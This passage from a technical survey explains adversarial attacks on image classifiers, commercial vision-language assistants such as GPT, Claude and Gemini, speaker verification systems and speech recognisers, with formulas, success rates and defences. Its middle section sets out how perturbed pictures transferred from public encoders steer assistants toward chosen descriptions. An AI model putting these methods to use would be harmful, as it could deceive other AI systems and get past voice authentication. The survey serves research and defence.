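Here pᵢ(t) is the probability that surrogate i assigns to the target for x + δ, the weights αᵢ add up to 1, and d measures the size of the perturbation. If four equally weighted surrogates assign the target probabilities of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.5 and the first term is about 0.69. In the experiments λ was zero, and the step size of the search determined the size of the perturbation.

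For each network in turn, Liu and colleagues used the other four as surrogates. The ranges below cover the four possible single surrogates:

| Network attacked | Untargeted success, one surrogate | Untargeted success, four surrogates | Target reached, one surrogate | Target reached, four surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 61–81% | 100% | 1–4% | 38% |
| ResNet-101 | 62–87% | 99% | 1–2% | 43% |
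| ResNet-50 | 66–83% | 98% | 0–3% | 46% |
| VGG-16 | 79–81% | 94% | 1–2% | 24% |
| GoogLeNet | 82–95% | 95% | 1% | 11% |

A perturbation that works on four networks presumably depends less on the particular features of any one. Attacks also seem to transfer better when the surrogates resemble the target. The three ResNets were the easiest to fool into giving a chosen label, and the surrogates for each included the other two.

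These perturbations were large: the typical change per value (the root mean square) was about 23 grey levels with one surrogate and about 30 for targeted attacks with four surrogates. An ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 caps the typical change at 16, and Carlini and Wagner needed only about 0.5 with full access to the network. When Liu and colleagues kept the typical change below 2, the perturbations still fooled the surrogate but didn't transfer well.

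Researchers working with small datasets had missed the difference between untargeted and targeted transfer mainly because they had only checked whether the second network made a mistake, not whether it gave the label the attacker wanted. Having few labels also makes the difference harder to see. A CIFAR-10 network that errs at random gives a particular wrong label one time in nine, compared with one in 999 for an ImageNet network.

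The shapes of the networks' decision regions help to explain the result. Liu and colleagues altered one picture along two directions in image space and mapped the labels that each network gave to the altered versions. The region with the correct label had a similar outline for all five networks, so a change large enough to leave it on one network usually left it on the others. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels. Each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels across the whole map, which helps to explain why a single step along the gradient rarely reaches a chosen target label.

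The networks' gradients were almost perpendicular to one another. This counts against an earlier explanation by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples transfer between models because the models learn similar weights.

The attack also worked on Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model, training data and list of labels were unknown to Liu and colleagues. They built targeted perturbations without querying Clarifai, then submitted the perturbed images. Clarifai's labels differed from ImageNet's, so an exact match with the target was often impossible, and the researchers judged the results themselves. For example, a picture of a pug with the target "sea lion" received the labels "sea seal" and "ocean". Of the images perturbed using four surrogates, 76% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 18% received labels close to the target. With VGG-16 as the only surrogate,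 the figures were 57% and 2%.

### Attacks by query

An attacker who can send pictures to the model doesn't need a surrogate. If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by raising and lowering one input value slightly and comparing the results:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ ( f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ) ) / 2h

Here f is the loss computed from the scores, h is a small number, and eᵢ changes only the i-th value. A full gradient takes two queries per value, or 6,144 for a CIFAR-10 picture. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) points out that an Inception v3 input has 268,203 values and so takes 536,406 queries. At 20 milliseconds a query, that gradient would take about three hours, and an attack with 300 steps would take more than five weeks.

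The attacker can reduce the number of queries by searching in fewer dimensions. Suppose the perturbation is a 32 × 32 colour grid, which the attacker enlarges to 299 × 299 before adding it to the picture. The attacker then has only 3,072 values to estimate, so a gradient takes 6,144 queries, as on CIFAR-10, and the same 300 steps take about ten hours. But the attacker can no longer set neighbouring pixels independently, which rules out some of the most efficient perturbations.

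ZOO, the attack Chen and his co-authors proposed, combines this idea with two others. It updates a few values at a time instead of estimating the full gradient first, and tries to work on the most important pixels first. They report that it was about as effective as the Carlini-Wagner attack on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) also describes the results as comparable, but notes that querying the model and estimating gradients took a lot of computation.

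Some methods, such as differential evolution and sparse random search, try changes and keep the ones that help instead of estimating gradients. Square Attack does the same for dense perturbations, changing whole squares at a time, which leaves fewer choices to search.

Attacks that rely on scores don't work if the model returns only its top label, because most small changes to a picture leave that label the same and the attacker can't tell whether they helped. Label-only attacks therefore usually start with a picture that already gets the wrong label and move it toward the original for as long as the label stays wrong. Repeatedly halving the gap between a wrongly labelled picture and a correctly labelled one locates the boundary between them to within a thousandth of the original gap in ten queries. The attacker then makes small random changes near the boundary and uses which ones flip the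 label to estimate the boundary's direction. Each query gives only a yes or no, so these attacks generally need many more queries than attacks that use scores.

### Models that describe pictures

Commercial assistants such as GPT, Claude and Gemini answer in sentences and don't normally return a score for each possible answer. Attackers have therefore mostly relied on transfer, now with public image encoders as the surrogates. An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers representing its content. Systems that describe pictures typically use one, and several good ones are public, including versions of CLIP. The attacker picks a target picture and perturbs the original until the public encoders represent the two similarly.

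The choice of surrogate seems to matter a lot. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling* (2025) computed perturbations on ordinary classifiers (ResNet-50, Inception v3 and a vision transformer) and tested them on five GPT, Gemini and Claude models. The models classified 79% of the clean pictures correctly, and the best earlier attack lowered this to 57%, a modest effect for an untargeted attack.

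Attacks on encoders achieve more, even with a target. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used three CLIP encoders to make GPT-4o describe something like the target picture 95% of the time. Its method, M-Attack, matches randomly cropped parts of the picture instead of the whole, which puts recognisable detail into the perturbation. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, several surrogates were essential, and success fell by about 40% with only one.

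#### What counts as success in free text

Unlike a classifier's top label, a description can partly match the target, so researchers have to decide how similar it must be for the attack to count as a success. In the usual test, the attacked model describes both the perturbed picture and the target picture, and a second language model rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the rating passes a threshold.

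The success rate can depend heavily on the threshold rating for counting an attack as successful. If five attacks are rated 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.8, the success rate is 80% with a threshold of 0.3 and 20% with a threshold of 0.5. Li and colleagues used 0.3, while *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) used 0.5.

Li and colleagues also used a stricter test. They listed keywords for each target by hand, such as "kid, eating, cake", and checked how many the description contained or implied. GPT-4o's descriptions matched all the keywords in only 13% of cases, while 95% passed the similarity test. The attack usually conveyed the target's general subject but seldom the whole scene.

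Untargeted attacks have no target description to compare with, so they need a different rule for success. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) counts a success when the similarity between picture and description falls below a threshold, and averages the result over thresholds from 0.20 to 0.40. Causing any error is still easier than causing a chosen one. In one test on open models, *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports success rates of 64% for untargeted attacks and 30% for targeted ones.

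#### Results on commercial models

Three papers from 2026 extend the targeted results to newer systems. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved M-Attack by averaging gradients over several crops. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) varied brightness and colour during the attack to make the perturbation less dependent on any one encoder. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) used answers from an open model to decide which parts of the picture to change most. All the results below are for targeted attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and none required querying the attacked model beforehand.

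| Study | Surrogate encoders | Pictures | Threshold | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 3 | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-4o 95%, Gemini 2.0 78%, Claude 3.5 29% |
| Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy | 8 | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-5 93%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 81%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 64% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 4 | 100 | 0.3 | GPT-6 Astra 60%, GPT-6.1 Sol 61%, Claude Sonnet 5.5 97% |
| Jia and colleagues | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol 61%, Claude Opus 5 76%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 81% |

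Newer models aren't consistently harder to fool. The original M-Attack's success rate fell from 95% of pictures on GPT-4o to 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but rose from 29% on Claude 3.5 to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Reasoning before answering doesn't offer much protection either. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the improved attack reached a 98% success rate on OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Some of o3's answers mentioned suspicious marks in the picture but still described the target.

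The perturbation budget matters much more, and a chosen answer is still hard to transfer with the smallest perturbations. M-Attack's success rate fell to 82% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 at 8/255, and to 26% and 1% at 4/255, the usual ImageNet budget. Zhao and colleagues found that every transfer attack they tested remained weak on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol at 4/255.

Success rates from different papers are not directly comparable, even for the same attack on the same model. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report 9% for M-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6, while Jia and colleagues report 42.5%, even under a stricter threshold. The two papers used different surrogates and different images. The automatic rating is probably not the main reason for the gap, because people agreed with it on 93.7% of the 300 answers that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked.

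Small samples are a more serious concern. Jia and colleagues' attack averaged 75.0% on six commercial models when tested with 1,000 pairs of pictures, but 85.5% with 100 pairs. They had used tests with 100 pairs to choose the attack's settings, which may have raised the score on the smaller sample.

Image processing still stops some of these attacks, though less reliably than in *MissClick*. On the 100 pairs, JPEG compression lowered the average success of Jia and colleagues' attack from 85.5% to 80.3%. A filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood lowered it to 60.5%. The best of the six defences they tried, a network trained to remove perturbations, lowered it to 58.7%.

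Differences in how companies prepare pictures can determine which model a perturbation fools. *Steal the Patch Size* (2026) inferred from outside that GPT-4o resizes pictures to 512 × 512 pixels, while Claude 3.7 lets the resolution vary, and that the two models divide pictures into patches of different sizes. With a budget of 8/255, perturbations designed to fool only GPT-4o produced the target output on 86.5% of pictures with GPT-4o and 4.5% with Claude. Perturbations designed to fool only Claude worked much less well, producing the target output on 18.5% of pictures with Claude and 62.5% with GPT-4o.

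Querying the attacked model can improve a transfer attack, but so far the gain looks small. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also tried a version that uses 121 queries per picture to find which regions the model's answers depend on. Success rose from 93% to 97% on GPT-5, from 81% to 85% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 64% to 70% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. With 100 pictures per model, differences of four to six points could easily be due to chance.

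## Do image attacks work unchanged on sounds with a fixed list of labels?

The main tools of image attacks, including the sign step, clipping, the Carlini-Wagner penalty and gradient-free searches, work with little change when a recogniser sorts recordings into a fixed list, such as ten command words or five emotions. Attackers had to solve two new problems. A system that recognises speakers can reject a voice altogether, so the attack must pass an acceptance threshold as well as outscore the other labels. And because most recognisers work on spectral features, the attacker must either compute gradients through the feature stage or turn altered features back into sound. With a fixed list, attackers don't face the further difficulty of producing a chosen sentence, which Carlini and Wagner took on in 2018.

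### Spoken commands

*Did you hear that?* (Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava, 2018) attacks a small network that recognises single words, such as "yes", "left" and "stop", in one-second recordings and labels about 90% of them correctly. The task has ten labels and 16,000 audio samples per clip, so it is closer to CIFAR-10 than to transcription.

The attack needs only the network's score for each word. It uses a genetic algorithm, which resembles the differential evolution of the one-pixel attack. It first creates a set of candidate clips by adding random noise to random subsets of the audio samples. It then draws pairs of candidates, favouring those with a high score for the target word, mixes each pair into a new clip, and occasionally adds more noise to the result. It repeats this mixing until the target word has the highest score or 500 rounds have passed.

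The noise affects only the lowest 8 of the 16 bits in each audio sample, so it can change a value by at most 255 of 65,536 levels. That is 0.4% of the range, compared with 3% for an image budget of 8/255. We can't tell from these percentages which change is easier to notice, partly because a quiet recording uses only a small part of the range.

Alzantot and his co-authors tried to get 500 clips misclassified as each of the nine wrong words. The attack succeeded in 87% of the 4,500 attempts, with a median time of 37 seconds, and an untargeted version always succeeded. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) repeated the targeted attack 1,800 times, and the network gave a wrong word, though not necessarily the target, in 93% of the runs.

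Twenty-three listeners then labelled 1,500 of the successful clips. They chose the original word 89% of the time, the target word 0.6% of the time and another word 9.4% of the time. The study gives no figure for unperturbed clips, so the noise may have caused only some of those mistakes.

Alzantot and colleagues chose a genetic algorithm because they believed there was no efficient way to compute gradients through the feature stage. But its formulas have derivatives almost everywhere, and later attacks on speaker recognition routinely use these derivatives.

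### How a speaker recogniser decides

A speaker recogniser ignores the words and compares the voice with recordings from people who have enrolled. It gives each enrolled speaker i a score Sᵢ(x). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, attacked systems that use these scores for different tasks:

- **Verification** has one enrolled speaker and accepts the voice if its score reaches a threshold θ (theta).
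- **Closed-set identification** always names the enrolled speaker with the highest score.
- **Open-set identification** also picks the highest score, but rejects the voice if that score is below θ.

Closed-set identification works like image classification. In verification, an impostor succeeds when the system falsely accepts them, which sometimes happens without any attack. Lowering the threshold admits more impostors, and raising it rejects more genuine speakers. An attack's success rate therefore has to be compared with the system's ordinary false acceptance rate. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) describes a test in which professional impersonators raised that rate only from 9.03% to 11.61%.

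### Finding a hidden threshold

FakeBob, the attack that Chen and colleagues developed, minimises

f(x′) = max( max(θ, maxᵢ≠ₜ Sᵢ(x′)) − Sₜ(x′), −κ )

This is the Carlini-Wagner penalty with θ added. Suppose θ is 1.45, the target speaker's score is 0.6 and the best other speaker's is 0.9. Then f is 0.85 when κ is zero. Without θ, f would be 0.3, and the search would stop once the target's score passed 0.9, where an open-set system would still reject the voice. Verification involves no other speakers, so the attack only has to raise S(x′) to θ.

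The attacker can see the scores but not θ. FakeBob estimates θ by starting with a voice that the system rejects, whose highest score must be below θ. It raises its guess by a tenth of that score, perturbs the voice until the highest score reaches the guess, and repeats if the system still rejects the voice. Once the system accepts, FakeBob takes the current score as its estimate. The estimate can't be lower than θ, and if it is slightly too high, the attack just does some unnecessary work. On one system, FakeBob estimated a threshold of 1.45 as 1.47. All its estimates for that system were within about 0.03 of the true value and took at most 13.4 minutes.

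FakeBob also has to estimate gradients. It sends the system 50 noisy copies of the recording and averages the noise patterns, weighting each by the resulting loss. Estimating them by changing one value at a time would take 96,000 queries for a three-second recording. The 50-query estimate is rough, but the attack uses only its sign to take a step, then clips the result, as image attacks do.

Chen and colleagues attacked i-vector and GMM, two statistical systems that don't use neural networks. They made about 100 attempts per task on each system, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 65 levels of a 16-bit recording.

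| Task | Average queries, i-vector | Average queries, GMM | Success rate on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-set identification | 6,200 | 2,000 | 99% |
| Verification | 4,200 | 1,950 | 99% |
| Open-set identification | 4,300 | 1,900 | 99% |

Closed-set identification took the most queries on i-vector even though it has no threshold. This is probably because only that test used enrolled speakers as sources, so the attack had to overcome their own high scores. The attack was also slower when the source and target speakers differed in gender, averaging 140 steps instead of 32 for open-set identification on i-vector.

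These systems were lenient, accepting 8% to 11% of ordinary impostors before any attack. Their leniency doesn't seem to explain the result, because Chen and colleagues found little difference when they set the threshold more strictly. They also attacked Talentedsoft, a commercial system that accepted only 0.15% of ordinary impostors. All 100 attempts succeeded, after no more than 2,500 queries on average.

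Microsoft's Azure service didn't return numerical scores, so the attack had to transfer from another system. As on ImageNet, this took a much larger perturbation. With a budget of 0.05, 25 times the earlier one, the open-set service labeled 26% of the recordings as the target speaker. The perturbation had about a fifth of the speech's power, compared with less than a thousandth in the direct attacks.

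Azure's verification service flagged 190 of 200 perturbed recordings as too noisy and accepted one of the other ten. Chen and colleagues report this as a 10% success rate, but the rate over all 200 attempts is 0.5%.

Listeners also judged whether two recordings came from the same person. They answered "same" 54.6% of the time when one recording was perturbed and 53.7% when neither was. The perturbation apparently didn't change whose voice people heard, but the test was weak because listeners recognised a genuine match only about half the time.

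### Newer speaker verification systems

Current speaker verification systems use a neural network to turn each recording into a few hundred numbers, then score how similar two such lists are. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, attacked four of these systems with PGD and a variant that adds momentum. They used code from a standard toolkit for image attacks and perturbed the waveform directly. The ℓ∞ budget was 30 levels, less than half of FakeBob's.

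The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the system's rate of accepting impostors equals its rate of rejecting genuine speakers. Without an attack, it was between 0.2% and 1.25%. After 200 attack steps, it was around 80% in most cases. On ECAPA-TDNN, one of the four systems, ℓ∞ PGD raised it to 27.9% after 10 steps, 70.6% after 50 and 80.6% after 200. Each step moved a value by only one level, so 10 steps could use at most a third of the budget.

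An equal error rate above 50% means the scores have become worse than guessing, but it doesn't measure how often impostors get in. Suppose a system accepts scores above 0.4, genuine speakers score at least 0.7, and an attack raises every impostor to 0.6. The system accepts every impostor, yet the equal error rate is zero because a threshold of 0.65 would separate the two groups perfectly. A system in use can't move its threshold after each attack, so the false acceptance rate at its actual threshold is more informative.

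When Bai and colleagues reran FakeBob and measured success at a fixed threshold, it succeeded 76.6% of the time, below the original 99% despite a larger perturbation budget of 160 levels. But they stopped after 150 rounds instead of 1,000, so the lower figure isn't good evidence that newer systems are more robust.

The perturbations were easy to disrupt if the attacker hadn't planned for it. Adding random noise to each recording cut ECAPA-TDNN's equal error rate under a 50-step attack from 69.35% to 4.05%, but raised the rate for ordinary recordings from 1.25% to 2.80%. Noise from a trained network cut FakeBob's success rate to 2.4%. Bai and colleagues report that this network also made the systems more robust against attackers with full access to it.

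The same methods can protect a speaker's privacy by making a voice unrecognisable. In *An Effective Energy Mask-based Adversarial Evasion Attacks against Misclassification in Speaker Recognition* (2026), the single-step fast gradient sign method raised one network's equal error rate from 0.25% to 41.67%, and PGD, which takes many steps, raised it to 43.48%. The results may be this close because hiding a voice is easier than imitating a particular one.

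### When the pixels are sound

Some researchers convert sound into a picture and attack the picture. Facchinetti, Simonetta and Ntalampiras (2024), in *A systematic evaluation of adversarial attacks against speech emotion recognition models*, trained networks to recognise five acted emotions in German, Italian and English. They converted each three-second clip into a spectrogram, a grid of 128 frequency bands by 261 short time frames. Each "pixel" is the energy in one band during one frame, on a logarithmic scale.

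They then ran seven untargeted attacks from an image-attack library on these grids. The table gives the networks' accuracy under six of them:

| Attack | German | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 87.2% | 91.1% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 10.9% | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| Repeated sign steps | 6.7% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ | 6.9% | 8.5% | 6.0% |
| Sparse attack guided by gradients | 1.3% | 2.2% | 1.7% |
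| Boundary attack, label only | 4.5% | 7.6% | 20.4% |
| One cell changed | 66.9% | 64.3% | 51.7% |
| Ten cells changed | 54.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% |

The reported accuracy without an attack is probably too high. Facchinetti and colleagues added stretched and pitch-shifted copies of the recordings before splitting the data, so versions of one recording could end up in both the training and test sets.

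Repeated sign steps left the same 6% to 8% accuracy at every budget, even though a large enough budget should fool the network on nearly every clip. This may be because the attack moved clips away from the label the network predicted rather than the true one. It could then have pushed some misclassified clips onto the correct label. The network misclassified 9% to 13% of clips before the attack, enough to account for all the remaining accuracy.

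Changing one spectrogram cell fooled the networks on roughly 26% of the correctly labelled German and Italian clips and 43% of the English ones. The one-pixel attack succeeded on 23% to 35% of the original CIFAR-10 pictures. One cell should matter less than one pixel, because a spectrogram has 33,408 cells and a CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels. The networks may have been unusually fragile, since each was trained on fewer than 1,000 original recordings.

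These figures come from altered spectrograms fed directly into the network. To attack a system that accepts recordings, the attacker has to turn the spectrogram back into sound, which can undo part of the perturbation. The frames overlap by half, so almost every moment of sound belongs to two of them. Changing the sound to alter one cell of the spectrogram therefore also alters its neighbours, and many altered spectrograms match no possible sound. The spectrogram also leaves out phase, the position of each wave in its cycle, so software has to estimate it when rebuilding the sound. The spectrogram that the recogniser computes from the rebuilt sound may therefore differ from the one the attacker designed.

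Small changes in the grid can also be easy to hear. Lowering every cell by the same amount on a logarithmic scale turns down the volume, and Facchinetti and colleagues found that listeners could usually detect the attacked clips because they were quieter.

Perturbing the waveform avoids the conversion, because the result is already a recording. According to *MDD* (2025), ECAPA-TDNN's feature stage produces 80 values for each 25-millisecond frame, with a new frame every 10 milliseconds, so changing one audio sample affects two or three frames. The change sounds like a tiny click and spreads its energy across all frequencies, unlike altering one cell of a spectrogram. The ℓ∞ attacks carry over to waveforms more naturally, since they make small changes to every value.

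Attacking the waveform may also be more efficient than attacking spectral features. Facchinetti and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which Gong and Poellabauer used the fast gradient sign method on the waveform to attack two emotion recognisers. The error rate rose from 16% to 48% on one network and from 15% to 42.5% on the other, where guessing between the two possible emotions would give 50%. Gong and Poellabauer found that these perturbations were smaller and more effective than perturbations of the spectral features.

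## How can a recording be made to transcribe as a chosen sentence?

An attacker who has a speech recogniser's weights can make it transcribe a recording as almost any chosen sentence by changing the audio slightly. The attacker uses gradient descent to adjust the waveform over hundreds or thousands of steps, minimising a loss computed over the whole target sentence. A single gradient step can cause transcription errors but is not enough to produce a chosen sentence. In 2018, Carlini and Wagner produced the exact target sentence in all 1,000 attempts. The same approach works on newer recognisers such as Whisper, but it fails more often.

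### Four obstacles

DeepSpeech, the recogniser that Carlini and Wagner attacked, scores individual symbols in each audio frame instead of whole sentences. Its 28 symbols are the 26 letters, the space and a "blank", which means no character.

The attacker also doesn't know which frames should carry which letters. The target "open the door" has 13 characters, and a three-second clip has 150 frames. The sentence could start early or late, and each letter could last for one frame or ten.

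The stages before and after the network create two more obstacles. The feature stage before it isn't linear, so doubling a change to the waveform doesn't double the change to the features. The decoder after it runs a search, which has no gradient.

Trial and error worked for ten command words but works poorly for full sentences. In *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, Olivier and Raj (2022) ran the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues on seven sentence recognisers. They aimed only to cause errors, because producing a full target sentence would have been much harder, but the share of wrong words still rose by only 8 to 20 percentage points.

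### How CTC scores a sentence

Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) deals with the unknown alignment by adding up all the possible ones. An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. To turn it into text, one merges neighbouring repeats and then removes the blanks. With a dash for the blank, Carlini and Wagner's example is

a a b – – b → a b – b → a b b

The blanks keep the two b's apart. The sequence a a b b b b, which has no blanks, would reduce to "a b". Hannun (2017), in *Sequence Modeling With CTC*, points out that "hello" needs a blank between its two l's for the same reason.

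The probability of an alignment is the product of its symbols' probabilities, and the probability of a text is the sum over all alignments that reduce to it:

P(text) = Σ P₁(π₁) · P₂(π₂) · … · P_T(π_T)

Here T is the number of frames, π is an alignment that reduces to the text, and Pᵢ(πᵢ) is the probability that the network gives to symbol πᵢ in frame i. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this sum.

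Suppose a clip has two frames, and in each the network gives "a" a probability of 0.4 and the blank 0.6. Three alignments reduce to the text "a": "a" in both frames, "a" then the blank, and the blank then "a". Their probabilities are 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24, so the text "a" has a total probability of 0.64 and a loss of about 0.45. The empty text has only one alignment, the blank in both frames, with a probability of 0.36.

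The alignments soon become too numerous to list. By Hannun's formula, a text of 50 letters without repeats has about 2 × 10⁴⁰ alignments with 100 frames, which is two seconds of sound for DeepSpeech. But an algorithm can merge alignments that reach the same point of the text at the same frame, and continue with their combined probability. This makes the sum of all the alignments' probabilities quick to compute, and an attacker can use its gradient.

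The decoder may still not return the text that is most probable under the loss. A greedy decoder takes the most probable symbol in each frame, so in the two-frame example it picks two blanks and returns nothing, although "a" is the more probable text. A beam-search decoder keeps several partial texts and adds up the probabilities of each one's alignments, so it would return "a". An attack that works on one decoder may therefore fail on the other.

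### Houdini

The most advanced earlier attack on whole sentences was Houdini, in which Cisse, Adi and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, tried to attack the measure people use to judge a recogniser instead of the loss used to train it. For speech, that measure is the word error rate: the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It jumps whenever a word changes and is flat in between, so it has no useful gradient. Houdini multiplies it by a smooth factor:

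P( γ > g(y) − g(ŷ) ) · WER(ŷ, y)

Here y is the correct sentence, ŷ is a wrong one, g is the network's score for a whole sentence, which CTC supplies, and γ is a random number from the standard normal distribution. If half the words in ŷ are wrong and its score is 1 higher than that of y, the factor is 0.84 and the loss is 0.42. If the difference grows to 3, the loss rises to almost 0.5. The loss never exceeds the true error rate, and approaches it as the difference grows.

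Cisse and colleagues attacked a recogniser modelled on DeepSpeech 2, using 2,620 clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. The recogniser's word error rate was 12% without an attack.

| ℓ∞ budget | Word error rate, CTC loss | Word error rate, Houdini |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20% | 46.5% |
| 0.1 | 29.8% | 66.5% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 85.4% |
| 0.3 | 68% | 96.1% |

Houdini did more damage at every budget, but the word error rate in its loss probably doesn't explain why. The wrong sentence ŷ was "Forty Two" for every clip, and the word error rate between two fixed sentences is constant, so it can't guide the search. The guidance must come from the loss's other factor, which compares the scores of the two sentences. The reported character error rates fit poorly with the table. At the largest budget, 96% of words were wrong but only 12% of characters, which is less than one per word.

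These budgets apply to the spectrogram, because the recogniser took spectrograms as its input. The researchers had to turn the altered spectrograms back into sound. In the published NIPS reviews of *Houdini* (2017), one reviewer reported hearing a buzz in the examples and suspected that this conversion caused it.

Targeted attacks worked only when the target sounded much like the original. For example, an attack on a clip of "a great saint saint Francis Xavier", with the target "a green thank saint frenzier", produced "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". When the target sounded less like the original, the recogniser made mistakes that did not necessarily resemble the target. Cisse and colleagues, who had made an image model report a standing person as lying down, concluded that targeted attacks seemed much harder on speech than on vision.

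### Following the gradient to the waveform

Carlini and Wagner showed the following year that the difficulty lay mostly in the attack. In a talk about the work, Carlini and Wagner described the CTC loss as the only necessary change to their image method. Their attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · CTC-Loss(x + δ, t)

while keeping the relative loudness of δ below a limit τ (tau). Relative loudness compares the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the clip, so at −20 dB the perturbation's peak is a tenth as high.

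Minimising the perturbation's peak directly would make the search swing back and forth, as in Carlini and Wagner's ℓ∞ attack on images. They instead minimise its ℓ2 size while capping the peak at τ, which starts high. They lower τ each time the attack reaches the target sentence, and stop when it no longer finds a solution.

The attack backpropagates the gradient of the loss through the recurrent network and the feature extraction stage to the audio samples. Each update changes the whole clip at once. Earlier attacks, called "hidden voice commands", built new sounds one frame at a time instead of altering existing ones.

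The search ran for up to 5,000 steps and took about an hour per clip on one GPU. Processing ten clips at once cut this to a few minutes each. Carlini and Wagner also added random noise during the search so that the result would still work after being rounded to 16-bit values.

They took the first 100 test clips from Mozilla's Common Voice collection and gave each one ten random wrong sentences as targets. An attack counted as successful only if the transcription matched the target exactly. All the attacks succeeded. The perturbations had a mean loudness of −31 dB relative to the clip, which means their peak was about 1/35 of the clip's. For 95% of the attacks, the relative loudness was between −15 and −45 dB.

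Each extra character in the target sentence requires a perturbation about 0.1 dB louder, so a hundred extra characters would add about 10 dB, roughly tripling its peak amplitude. Longer recordings seemed easier to attack, which roughly cancels this effect, but Carlini and Wagner couldn't establish that with statistical confidence.

The 100% success rate was measured on one recogniser, whose weights the researchers had, using files they fed in directly. Ordinary noise or MP3 compression destroys these perturbations unless the attacker allows for it in advance.

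### Fixing the alignment

Minimising the CTC loss makes the perturbation louder than necessary, because the loss also falls when letters that are already right become more certain. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter has to change, but the attack keeps making the "A" more certain too.

Carlini and Wagner therefore added another stage. They take a perturbation that already works, read off which symbol leads in each frame, and keep that alignment π fixed. They then minimise

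‖δ‖₂² + Σᵢ cᵢ · max( maxₛ≠πᵢ yᵢ(s) − yᵢ(πᵢ), 0 )

where yᵢ(s) is the score of symbol s in frame i. This is their image penalty, applied to each frame separately. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, but its description makes the intention clear.) Once the right symbol leads in a frame, that frame adds nothing more to the loss. Each frame also has its own weight cᵢ, because some characters are harder to produce, and a single weight large enough for those would be too large for the rest.

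This lowered the mean relative loudness from −31 to −38 dB, so the perturbation's peak fell by more than half. But the quieter perturbations work reliably only against a greedy decoder. With beam search, the transcript was often closer to the target than to the original but didn't match the target exactly. The two-frame example suggests this may be because the attack stops as soon as the desired symbol is slightly more likely than any other in each frame, and the remaining probability can add up to make a different text more likely overall.

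### Music, silence and very fast text

The same method works on recordings without speech and on unusual targets:

| Attack | Relative loudness |
|---|---|
| Random sentence, CTC loss | −31 dB on average |
| Random sentence, fixed alignment, greedy decoder only | −38 dB on average |
| Sentence hidden in classical music | −20 dB on average |
| Text of 50 characters a second | −18 dB on average |
| Silence | below −45 dB |

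For music, Carlini and Wagner used five-second clips and 20,000 steps. Music is probably harder because it contains no speech sounds to reuse, so the perturbation has to supply every letter.

Silence is the easiest target because the attack only has to make the blank or the space the most probable symbol in every frame. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings seemed easier to attack, since the attacker can silence unwanted sounds and keep those that fit the target.

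DeepSpeech writes at most one character per frame, which limits it to fifty characters a second. At that rate the text has only one possible alignment, so the attacker can use the frame-by-frame penalty from the start. Text with double letters can't quite reach this rate, because the two letters need a blank between them.

### Why a single step can't dictate a sentence

Carlini and Wagner compared two directions for changing a clip: the single step of the fast gradient sign method, and a perturbation they already knew worked. They plotted the CTC loss at increasing distances from the original clip along each. The loss fell faster at first along the gradient direction but soon levelled off. Along the other direction, it kept falling until the recogniser output the target sentence. They attribute this to the feature stage and the many steps of the recurrent network, both of which are highly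 nonlinear.

A single step did cause untargeted errors. Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, found the same on DeepSpeech 2 and on a newer transformer recogniser built with the Espresso toolkit. They aimed each attack at a random phrase of about the right length. With the perturbation limited to 0.01, on a scale where the waveform runs from −1 to 1, a single step raised the word error rate from 10.9% to 77.9% on DeepSpeech 2 and from 4.4% to 65.3% on Espresso. But the transcripts still matched almost none of the target phrase.

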